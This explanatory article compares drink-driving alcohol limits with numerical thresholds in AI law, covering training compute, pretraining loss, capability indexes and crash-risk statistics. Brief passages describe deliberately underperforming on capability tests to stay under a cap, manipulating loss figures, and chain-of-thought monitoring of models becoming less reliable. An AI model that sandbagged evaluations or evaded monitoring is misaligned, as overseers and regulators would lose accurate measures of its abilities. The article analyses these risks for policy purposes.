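# How to set numerical limits for AI from uncertain risk evidence, with lessons from drink-driving law

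## Risk curves, legal limits and the numbers now in force

In most countries, it is an offence to drive with more than a fixed concentration of alcohol in the blood, however well the person drives. Legislatures set these limits over several decades, using crash studies in their debates, and have tended to lower them. Since 2023, governments have also begun to write numerical thresholds into rules for artificial intelligence, usually based on the amount of computation used to build a model, the trained program behind a chatbot or similar system. Developers whose models exceed the threshold take on extra legal duties.

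Drink-driving law and AI regulation both set limits on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of a risk that officials cannot observe. Police cannot observe the chance that a driver will crash, and regulators cannot observe the chance that a model will help someone cause a disaster. Police can measure alcohol, though, and regulators can ask about computation. Older traffic law did not use a proxy. *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving*, a European review, reports that being drunk in charge of a vehicle was an offence well before the motor age, but was hard to enforce. By 1960, research had also made it clear that modest amounts of alcohol impair driving, so many impaired drivers were far from drunk.

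### Relative risk and the studies behind it

Relative risk is the chance of harm at a given level divided by the chance at a reference level, such as zero alcohol. Take an invented town and count every car trip in a month:

| Driver | Trips with a crash | Trips without | All trips | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 50 | 99,950 | 100,000 | 0.05% |
| Blood alcohol of 0.08 | 10 | 4,990 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

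The relative risk at 0.08 is 0.2 divided by 0.05, or 4. Both chances are small, and 998 of every 1,000 drinking trips in this town end without a crash. Sober drivers account for 50 of the 60 crashes because there are so many more of them. The relative risk therefore shows how much more likely a driver at 0.08 is to crash than a sober driver, but it is a poor guide to the total harm on the roads. A risk curve plots this ratio against the alcohol level, using values at 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and so on.

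No real town records every trip, so researchers usually start from the crashes. In a case-control study they compare people who suffered the harm (the cases) with similar people who did not (the controls). Here they would test all 60 drivers who crashed and every hundredth driver who did not, which gives about 1,000 sober controls and 50 at 0.08. The ratio of drinkers to sober drivers is 10 to 50, or 0.2, among the cases and 50 to 1,000, or 0.05, among the controls. Dividing 0.2 by 0.05 gives 4 again. This figure is an odds ratio, which is almost the same as the relative risk when the harm is rare.

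That figure of 4 rests on ten drinking drivers who crashed. By chance, another month might have produced six or fifteen. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Statisticians construct it so that, if a study were repeated many times, 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value. For the invented sample, the interval runs from about 1.9 to 8.3, which covers both a mild problem and a severe one. Pooling more data narrows it. *Focus on*, a review of alcohol's part in injuries, describes a pooled analysis of 15 emergency-department studies in seven countries. Patients with measurable alcohol in their blood had 2.4 times the odds of injury of any kind, with an interval of 1.9 to 3.0. At a blood alcohol level of 0.10 or above, the figure was 2.9.

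An interval of that sort accounts only for chance. The controls in those hospital studies were uninjured patients in the same emergency departments, who may well drink more than their neighbours because drinking also makes people ill. That would lower the estimate, however many patients the researchers added. The researchers left out people who came in mainly for intoxication or withdrawal, but this removes only the most obvious part of the problem.

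A confounder is a third factor associated with both the exposure and the harm, which distorts the apparent link between them. Suppose all 5,000 drinking trips in the invented town took place after midnight, when tired, sober drivers crash on 0.1% of their trips. Compared with those drivers, the relative risk is 2, and half of the apparent effect of alcohol was due to the hour. Kuypers, Legrand and colleagues (2012), in *A Case-Control Study Estimating Accident Risk for Alcohol, Medicines and Illegal Drugs*, took blood from 337 drivers who had accidents and 2,726 controls. About 48% of the accident drivers tested positive for at least one substance, against 11% of the controls. The researchers adjusted for age, gender and time period before estimating risk from that gap. Such adjustments can correct only for recorded factors, and a driver's temper is not usually recorded.

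According to the summary in *Impact of a New Law to Reduce the Legal Blood Alcohol Concentration*, the relative risk of a crash begins to rise at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.04 to 0.05 and climbs steadily above 0.10. This risk curve is an average over very different people. Hingson and Winter's *Epidemiology and Consequences of Drinking and Driving* (2003) reported that men aged 22 to 45, people with earlier drink-driving convictions and drivers without seat belts were disproportionately likely to be involved in fatal alcohol-related crashes.

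### Units: alcohol in blood and breath, computation in FLOP

Blood-alcohol concentration (BAC) is the number of grams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood, written as a percentage. A BAC of 0.08 is 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres, or 0.8 grams per litre. Countries use different forms in their statutes.

Police mostly test breath, which holds roughly two thousand times less alcohol than the same volume of blood, so a legislature often has to set separate limits for blood and breath, which may not agree. Sun (2026) reported in *Lower alcohol limits, jail for first-time drink-driving offenders proposed* that Singapore pairs 80 milligrams in blood with 35 micrograms in breath, an implied ratio of about 2,300 to 1. Its home affairs ministry wants to replace them with 30 milligrams and 15 micrograms, which implies 2,000 to 1. At the older ratio, a driver with 32 milligrams in blood would show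 about 14 micrograms in breath, and so would be over the new blood limit but under the new breath limit. *Driver, vehicle, and environmental risk factors for crash-level major trauma*, a study of Taiwanese crashes, mislabels the legal limit as a "BAC" of 0.15 milligrams per litre, which is a breath figure corresponding to a BAC of roughly 0.03.

The AI rules mostly measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second, the usual measure of a chip, would then be the car's speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^26, also written 1e26, is ten times 10^25. A single chip sustaining 10^15 operations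 a second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and ten thousand such chips would take about 116 days.

Developers use those operations in two main stages. In pretraining, the model gains its general knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text across a large, varied collection. The standard measure of progress is pretraining loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and estimates have typically covered only the final pretraining run. A statute that sets a figure in FLOP therefore also has to specify which stages count towards it.

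A capability test measures whether the finished model can do a particular task. One widely used test, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Others ask a model to find security holes in software, which is closer to what worries regulators. Loss falls fairly smoothly as compute grows, but test scores can jump. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and scores rose well above chance only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute these jumps to all-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit for a nearly correct sum, though for some purposes only an exactly correct answer is useful.

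### Thresholds, triggers and caps

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested in 2024, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. The rule compares a quantity of interest, such as training compute, with a value, such as 10^26 FLOP, and whoever exceeds the value faces more regulatory scrutiny. In everyday use, "threshold" means only the value. The report's definition is useful because it includes the quantity being measured, and a value is only as good as the quantity it is compared with.

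Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge a problem that changing the value of a threshold can't fix: "Most risks vary continuously, whereas thresholds set discrete boundaries". A driver at 0.079 and a driver at 0.081 are about equally dangerous, but only the second breaks a limit of 0.08. Similarly, a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP is hardly safer than one trained with 10.1 × 10^25. The paper also points out that a threshold necessarily centres on what people can measure, even when the underlying risk can't be fully measured.

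A trigger is a threshold that imposes duties on anyone who passes it but does not forbid passing it. For example, an American bank that reaches $250 billion in assets comes under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. A cap is a threshold that nobody may pass, or that people may pass only after meeting stated conditions. For example, the United States limits lead in products for young children to 100 parts per million.

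Drink-driving limits cap a driver's alcohol level, while the AI thresholds now in force trigger further requirements. Alcohol limits have taken two legal forms. Under a per se limit, the reading is itself the offence, and the prosecutor need not show that the driver was impaired. Under a presumption, which is weaker, the law draws a conclusion from the number unless the other side disproves it. *CDC Grand Rounds*, a review from the American public health agency, reports that the first limit in the United States, set at 0.15 by Indiana in 1939, was a presumption. The European Union's AI Act also uses one. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to count as a model with systemic risk.

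### The numbers in December 2026

The alcohol limits below are those for ordinary adult drivers.

| Place | Number | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | BAC 0.02 | In force |
| Japan | BAC 0.03 | In force |
| Germany | BAC 0.05 | In force |
| Italy | BAC 0.05 | In force; a change in how police read the device is pending |
| Scotland | BAC 0.05 | In force since December 2014 |
| England and Wales | BAC 0.08 | In force; a cut is under debate |
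| Singapore | BAC 0.08 | Ministry proposed 0.03 in July 2026 |
| United States, most states | BAC 0.08 | In force; Utah has 0.05 |
| European Union | More than 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| California | More than 10^26 FLOP | In force |
| New York | More than 10^26 FLOP | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |

Some of the alcohol rules in the table have changed or may change. Scotland lowered its limit from 0.08, and *An evaluation of the effects of lowering blood alcohol concentration limits* (Haghpanahan, Lewsey and colleagues, 2019) used the change as a natural experiment. A similar cut in England and Wales was still under debate in October 2026, when *Drink-drive limit cut is not the answer to safer roads* (Irving, 2026), published in a pub-trade magazine, argued that it would hurt rural pubs and that tougher enforcement would do more for safety. Italy's draft highway code would keep the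 current limit but have police subtract 2% from every reading, so a driver who blows 0.51 grams per litre would drop to 0.4998 and go free (O'Sullivan, 2026, *New Highway Code, alcohol behind the wheel*).

The AI rows are harder to compare than they look, because the jurisdictions do not all count computation the same way. California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's briefing. New York's rule is the same (New York State Senate, *Section 1420*). The European total also includes computation used to generate synthetic training data. California and New York also set a revenue threshold, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest obligations. California's Department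 of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review. Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report.

The alcohol limits span a fourfold range, although alcohol affects drivers in Sweden and England in much the same way. The countries disagree about how much extra risk to accept and how much to interfere with people's evenings, and they can debate this because the risk curve has been measured. American states began cutting their limits from 0.15 to 0.10 in the 1960s as evidence on BAC and fatal crashes built up, and later cut them to 0.08. A legislator who proposed a limit could say what the crash risk was at that level.

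Nobody derived the AI numbers from such a curve. Article 51, as set out by the AI Act Service Desk, obliges the European Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", which ties the figure to how advanced the technology is, not to a level of danger. That figure dates from 2023. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The missing link between threshold and risk is clearest in New York's statute, which also quantifies the harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The findings in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026)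 mention "concern" that advanced systems could pose such risks, but contain no estimate of how the chance of a catastrophe changes between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, or anywhere else on the scale.

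## Choosing the quantity to measure

Before anyone can draw a risk curve, someone has to choose the quantity that goes along its horizontal axis. A quantity suits a legal limit if it does reasonably well on five tests:

- It tracks the risk, so that higher readings go with more danger.
- Officials can measure it before the harm happens.
- Outsiders can check a reading without taking the word of the person or company concerned.
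- Nobody can cheaply change the reading while leaving the danger as it was.
- The same reading means the same thing for everyone.

### From the look of a driver to the alcohol in the blood

Before chemical tests, a police officer or doctor used the smell of a driver's breath, slurred speech and an unsteady walk to judge whether the driver was drunk. An officer could do this before a crash, but two officers could disagree about the same driver, and a court could not repeat the examination weeks later. The method also favoured heavy drinkers, who develop tolerance. A regular drinker may walk a straight line at an alcohol level that would leave an occasional drinker swaying, but tolerance does less to preserve the skills a driver needs in an emergency.

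Counting drinks would be more objective, but the same drinks affect people differently. The Swedish physiologist Erik Widmark put numbers on the difference. In the 1920s he developed a way to measure alcohol in a few drops of blood, and in 1932 he published an equation that forensic scientists still use. In modern units:

BAC = 100 × A ÷ (r × W) − 0.015 × t

Here A is the alcohol drunk in grams, W is body weight in grams and t is the number of hours since drinking began. The factor r averages about 0.68 for men and 0.55 for women, whose bodies on average hold less water for the alcohol to spread through. BAC falls by roughly 0.015 an hour. If a man of 80 kg and a woman of 60 kg each drink 40 grams of alcohol, or three to four small glasses of wine, then after two hours his BAC is about 0.044 and hers about 0.091. A limit on the number of drinks would treat them alike, although he could drive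 legally in Germany and she would be over even England's higher limit.

Widmark's method needed blood and a laboratory. Robert Borkenstein, a captain in the Indiana State Police, invented the Breathalyzer in 1954. The driver blew into a tube, and the machine passed a fixed volume of breath through a yellow chemical solution. Alcohol made the colour fade, and a light meter measured the fading to estimate BAC. A trained officer could get a reading within minutes.

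With those two inventions, BAC met most of the criteria. Police can take a reading before any crash, and a second machine or a blood sample can confirm it. A driver can lower the true level only by waiting, and going from 0.08 to 0.05 takes about two hours.

BAC works less well as a common scale. Two drivers at 0.06 may differ in tolerance and, more importantly, in experience, which is one reason many countries set lower limits for new drivers. BAC also measures only alcohol, so a driver who has taken sleeping pills can have a BAC of zero. These faults make the relationship between BAC and risk less precise, but they do not reverse it, since no group of drivers becomes safer by going from 0.02 to 0.10.

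### The candidates for AI

Legislators, companies and researchers have used or proposed five kinds of quantity for AI. The table sets them beside BAC.

| Quantity | Tracks the risk | Measurable before harm | Outsiders can check | Costly to manipulate | Same meaning for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Training compute | Loosely, and less than it did | Yes, even before training | Partly, through suppliers of computing power | Partly | No, because efficiency varies |
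| Pretraining loss | Partly; misses later training | Yes, after pretraining | Only with access to the model | No | Only within one developer's series |
| Capability index | General ability, not danger as such | Yes, after training | Partly | Partly | Roughly |
| Test of one dangerous ability | Most closely | Yes, after training | Only with access to the model | Partly | Mostly, if testers follow one method |
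| Revenue or spending | Hardly | Yes | Yes, through audited accounts | Yes | Yes, but about money |

Revenue is the simplest quantity to measure, because accountants already audit it and a dollar means the same thing in every company. But a start-up funded by investors could build a highly capable model with no revenue, and a firm with large sales may never train one. The $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York makes more sense for deciding who can afford the heaviest duties. Spending on a model is more closely related to the danger, but it indicates the model's ability mainly because it buys computation.

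### Training compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued for using compute because it correlates with both capability and risk, developers can quantify it early in a model's life, and outsiders can verify it. The American federal government also used a compute threshold at the time but has since withdrawn it. Heim and Koessler called compute an imperfect proxy and proposed it as a first filter. A developer that exceeded the threshold would have to notify the regulator and have the model examined, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needed.

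Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) came to much the same view in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study with the same title for the European Commission's research centre, but this is not independent support because Heim was also a co-author. They based the link between compute and capability on scaling laws, the regular pattern by which models improve as developers add computation. They noted that compute also tracks cost, so the rule falls on the companies with the most resources. They judged that other measures available before a model's release did worse.

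A developer can calculate the amount of computation used in training from either the model or the hardware. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, so a model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and busy 40% of the time, perform the same number in 104 days. An inspector who knows the chips and the dates can compare the two figures, and a company that rents out the chips can support the hardware figure without seeing the model.

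Compute has the same weakness as a count of drinks: it measures what went in, but the effect depends on who used it and how. Developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation, so the AI equivalent of Widmark's r changes every year. Erben and colleagues accepted that the link between pretraining compute and capability had already weakened, because developers were training models on text written by other models and letting models compute for longer while answering, which adds ability without adding to the pretraining total. The researchers therefore advised against using a compute threshold to mark a fixed level of ability, and thought it would work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models of the day.

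Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of Cohere, a company that sells language models, made a harsher case in a 2024 essay, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, so a fixed number would fail to pick out the dangerous models. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023. Within a year, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed it with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

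Much of the evidence since then has favoured Hooker on this point. In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them far less. His statement, reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), covered models that had advanced the state of the art. California and New York set their thresholds at the same figure, but both also count later training, which may take some of these models over it. Even so, a threshold meant for the world's most advanced models is now near or above the amount of compute that some of them use.

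### Tests of what a model can do

A regulator could avoid the efficiency problem by measuring the finished model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how this might work for biological weapons. In an uplift trial, novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. This measures something much closer to the harm than a count of arithmetic operations does.

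Testing a model for dangerous abilities is also slow and narrow. Each danger needs its own trial, the trial can start only when the model exists, and the result depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities. Rules that take effect when a model reaches a certain ability depend on measuring that ability accurately. Sixteen AI companies had signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, argued that capability evaluations were not on track for the role that policymakers and companies expected of them.

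Written tests are cheaper, but they become less useful for setting limits as models approach the maximum score. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answered every question correctly would score only around 93%. No model would have reached a threshold of 95%, and nearly every leading model would now exceed one of 85%.

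A capability index avoids this problem by combining many tests. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It uses item response theory, a statistical method also used for school tests, which places task difficulty and model ability on a single scale. In the simplest version, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% if the model's ability is one unit above the task's difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units above. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of technical notes, analysts can estimate a model's score from any subset of the tests, and can add harder tests as older ones become too easy.

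The index's numbers look more exact than they are. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, because the statistical model determines the size of each step. A rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same gain as a rise from 140 to 150. An index is therefore better for ranking models than for measuring how much more capable one is than another. The post makes a similar complaint about pretraining loss, which it compares to human reaction time.

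Developers can also influence the scores. The evaluation group METR publishes a widely cited measure, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reported that 97 of METR's 170 tasks came from a collection in which about 34% of the tasks have public solutions, so some answers may have been in the models' training data. *How to game the METR plot*, an online post, noted that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes would change the result considerably.

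These critics worried about inflated scores, but a developer under a cap would want low ones. It could hold a model back during the test, or leave out the tools and prompting that help it perform best.

### Pretraining loss and the dispute of late 2026

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is simple to calculate. Raschka (2026) explains the steps in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. At each point in a passage the model has not seen, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that comes next, and then averages the results. If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the four values would be 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss would be 0.83, with most of it coming from the token given a probability of 0.1.

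In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He argued that most of what goes into a modern model is a way of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces, so developers should watch how well the model predicts, which loss measures. He published OpenAI's own figures, although they show competitors where the company stands.

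The figures are losses for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These are small changes in prediction, since a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token, 0.91 to 40% and 0.76 to 47%.

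This is about as close as anyone has come to marking points on a risk curve for AI, but it is still some way short. The vertical axis shows ability, not harm, and OpenAI matched the abilities to the numbers after the fact. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of disaster from advanced AI, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. It adds that OpenAI itself acknowledged that its sample of unseen text was small. Pachocki also cautioned that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, does not lower the model's loss, although it can make the model much better at solving problems.

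Anthropic's reply started from that caveat. On 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He published Anthropic's own curve in return, but gave three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

His main objection is that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures. As an invented example, one rule might stop any model with a loss below 0.89, and another any model with an index above 140.

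| Model | Loss | Index | Under the loss limit | Under the index limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Stopped |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Stopped |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | Stopped | Allowed |

The loss limit stops GPT-4.5 but allows o3, which scores 12 points higher. OpenAI gave o1 and o3 much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o, and this hardly changed their loss. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A breath test that detected beer but not spirits would have a similar fault. This fault is worse than the differences in tolerance between drivers, because it can put two models in the wrong order.

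The index in this comparison is Anthropic's own. It uses hundreds of tests, mostly internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, another page of the same technical notes. The 12-point gap is therefore weak evidence, but there is separate support for the conclusion that loss misses a large part of progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, that had the same loss but were released at different times. Their scores on the Epoch index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), whether loss was measured on code, web pages or other text. If the same were true at the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it would be, especially once a cap had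 pushed developers to look for gains elsewhere.

METR's researchers suggest that the two measures diverge because some models, besides predicting text better, make better use of extra output, such as long chains of reasoning, which the tests behind an index allow. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports this as a hypothesis from a preliminary note. METR offered it as a possible reason why loss began to fall faster in 2026 while the indexes showed no matching change.

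Loss may still indicate a danger that an index misses. In September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI oversaw its models mainly by reading their chains of thought, and that this method was becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining was making models much smarter even when they did not reason in words. If so, a model with a low loss could be harder to supervise than one with the same index score that has to write its reasoning down. This is the best argument for keeping loss among the measures. To base a limit on loss, however, a regulator would need to know how often monitoring fails at each level.

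The second drawback Kaplan raised is that developers can manipulate the loss figure by changing how they organise training or format the test text. A company facing a limit would want its loss to look worse, which is much easier than making a real improvement. It could, for instance, keep some code out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. The finished model would be about as capable, but its pretraining loss on code would be higher. Kaplan thought that avoiding a limit this way would cost almost nothing, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

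Companies' loss figures also can't be compared directly, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only the shapes of the two published curves are comparable. Loss per token depends on how a model splits up text, because a model that uses longer tokens has to predict more at each step. Officials could partly fix these problems by testing every model on the same secret collection of text and averaging loss by character instead of by token. But a developer could still weaken the model's pretraining on whatever kind of text the officials chose.

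The third drawback is that a rule limiting only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) mentions another concern from Anthropic, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways of training.

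Kaplan proposed tracking loss together with a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He offered to share data with OpenAI and others, and described the evidence as preliminary. Anthropic had already published related figures in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much of Anthropic's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

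Using several measures makes manipulation harder, because a trick that worsens the loss figure doesn't change the index, but someone has to decide how to combine them. Under the two invented limits above, a rule that stops models that break either limit would stop o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, while a rule that stops only models that break both would stop none of the four. Most of Kaplan's measures also come from inside the company subject to the limit, so outsiders can check them only if the company lets them. Of the candidates closely tied to training, only compute leaves substantial evidence with somebody else, such as the owner of the data centre. That is a good reason to keep it as the first filter, even though it is becoming a weaker guide to what a model can do.

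## Estimating a risk curve from crash data

A BAC of 0.08 means little to a legislator until someone has measured how often drivers at 0.08 crash. Researchers in Toronto and Bratislava made early attempts to measure this in the 1950s, but the study that shaped the law came from Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 1964. *Grand Rapids Effects Revisited*, by Krüger, Kazenwadel and Vollrath, describes the 1964 study's risk curve as a basic argument for the limits that several countries set, including Germany.

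### The Grand Rapids study

Robert Borkenstein, the inventor of the Breathalyzer, led the study for Indiana University. His team chose Grand Rapids because it had 201,000 people, was separate from any larger city and had several thousand accidents a year. In *Alcohol and Road Accidents* (1966), Allsop described the study's method and reanalysed its published counts for Britain's Road Research Laboratory.

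From July 1962 to June 1963, the team tried to reach every driver in an accident that the police investigated on the spot. An interviewer questioned the driver and collected a breath sample in a plastic bag for the Breathalyzer. Of the 9,353 drivers in these accidents, the team missed 2,764, some others refused, and 5,985 gave a usable reading.

The controls had to be people who were driving in the same places at the same times but did not crash. The researchers made a punched card for each of the 27,000 accidents in the city over the previous three years and drew 2,000 cards at random. For each card, a survey team went to the block where the accident happened, at the same hour and on the same weekday, close to the same date, and stopped four vehicles at random. This way, if accidents clustered near bars on Saturday nights, the controls did too. More than 97% of these drivers cooperated,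 and 7,590 gave a reading.

| BAC | Accident drivers | Controls | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.01 | 4,992 | 6,756 | 1 |
| 0.01–0.019 | 188 | 276 | 0.92 |
| 0.02–0.029 | 95 | 134 | 0.96 |
| 0.03–0.039 | 57 | 96 | 0.80 |
| 0.04–0.049 | 66 | 83 | 1.08 |
| 0.05–0.059 | 50 | 56 | 1.21 |
| 0.06–0.069 | 46 | 44 | 1.41 |
| 0.07–0.079 | 36 | 32 | 1.52 |
| 0.08–0.089 | 39 | 28 | 1.88 |
| 0.09–0.099 | 39 | 27 | 1.95 |
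| 0.10–0.119 | 92 | 21 | 5.9 |
| 0.12–0.139 | 73 | 20 | 4.9 |
| 0.14–0.159 | 54 | 7 | 10.4 |
| 0.16 and over | 158 | 10 | 21.4 |

The last column gives odds ratios relative to drivers with a BAC under 0.01. The odds ratio at 0.06 to 0.069 is 1.41, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 2.1, so chance alone could explain the whole increase. The increase was statistically significant only from 0.08 upwards. The top of the curve is also imprecise, even with more than 13,000 drivers, because only 17 controls had a BAC of 0.14 or more. The interval for the 0.14 to 0.159 band runs from about 5 to 23.

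The figures that people usually quote from Grand Rapids are higher: about 2 times the sober risk at 0.06, 6 to 7 times at 0.10 and 25 times at 0.15. They are estimates of the risk of *causing* an accident, whereas the table gives the risk of being in one. The team assumed, without judging fault in each case, that all 622 drivers in single-vehicle accidents had caused them, and that exactly half of the 5,366 drivers in other accidents had caused theirs. It treated the remaining 2,683 as innocent drivers who happened to be passing, with the same spread of alcohol levels as the controls.

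Those assumptions make it possible to estimate the number of innocent drivers in each band and subtract them. There were 2,683 innocent drivers and 7,590 controls, or 0.35 innocent drivers for each control. In the 0.14 to 0.159 band, the 7 controls therefore correspond to about 2.5 innocent drivers, which leaves 51.5 of the 54 crash drivers at fault. The same subtraction leaves 2,604 of the 4,992 sober crash drivers at fault. The ratio of at-fault drivers to controls is 7.4 in the drinking group and 0.39 in the sober group, which gives a relative risk of 19, compared with 10 before the subtraction. The team's published curve, which smooths out the jumps between bands, reaches about 25. Allsop called the procedure somewhat arbitrary and advised considerable caution with its results.

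Allsop also found small faults in the choice of controls. Each card produced four controls, however many vehicles the accident had involved. Single-vehicle accidents probably happen more often late at night, when more drivers have been drinking, so the controls probably included slightly too many drinkers. That would make the curve a little too flat. Allsop judged that correcting such errors would not substantially change the conclusions.

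### The dip at low readings

In the table, drivers with a little alcohol look safer than sober ones, because all three ratios between 0.01 and 0.039 are below 1. Borkenstein's team suggested that either a small amount of alcohol improves driving, or the people who stop at a small amount are better drivers for some other reason. If the first explanation were true, a limit of 0.02 would make the roads more dangerous.

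Chance is one possible explanation. Allsop tested the lowest four bands together and found that sampling error could easily account for the differences. But confounding could also produce the pattern, even in a sample of unlimited size. Suppose that people who drink often are safer drivers when sober than people who rarely drink, perhaps because more of them are middle-aged. The figures below show how many trips ended in a crash in an invented town with both kinds of driver.

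| BAC | Rare drinkers | Frequent drinkers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 of 800,000 (0.100%) | 80 of 200,000 (0.040%) | 880 of 1,000,000 (0.088%) |
| 0.03 | 12 of 10,000 (0.120%) | 20 of 40,000 (0.050%) | 32 of 50,000 (0.064%) |
| 0.08 | 8 of 2,000 (0.400%) | 16 of 10,000 (0.160%) | 24 of 12,000 (0.200%) |

At 0.03, alcohol raises the risk by 20% for rare drinkers and by 25% for frequent drinkers. In the pooled column the risk falls by 27%, because rare drinkers make 80% of the sober trips but only 20% of the trips at 0.03. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. The mixture also distorts the rest of the curve. At 0.08, the risk is four times the sober risk in each group, but only 2.3 times in the pooled column.

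The Grand Rapids interviewers had asked drivers how often they drank, so Allsop could make the same comparison with real data. The accident rates here are relative to the average for all the drivers compared.

| Reported drinking | Accident rate under 0.01 | Accident rate at 0.01–0.049 | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly or less | 1.09 | 1.30 | 1.19 |
| Monthly | 1.13 | 1.20 | 1.06 |
| Weekly | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
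| Three times a week | 0.67 | 0.76 | 1.13 |
| Daily | 0.39 | 0.57 | 1.46 |
| Everyone | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

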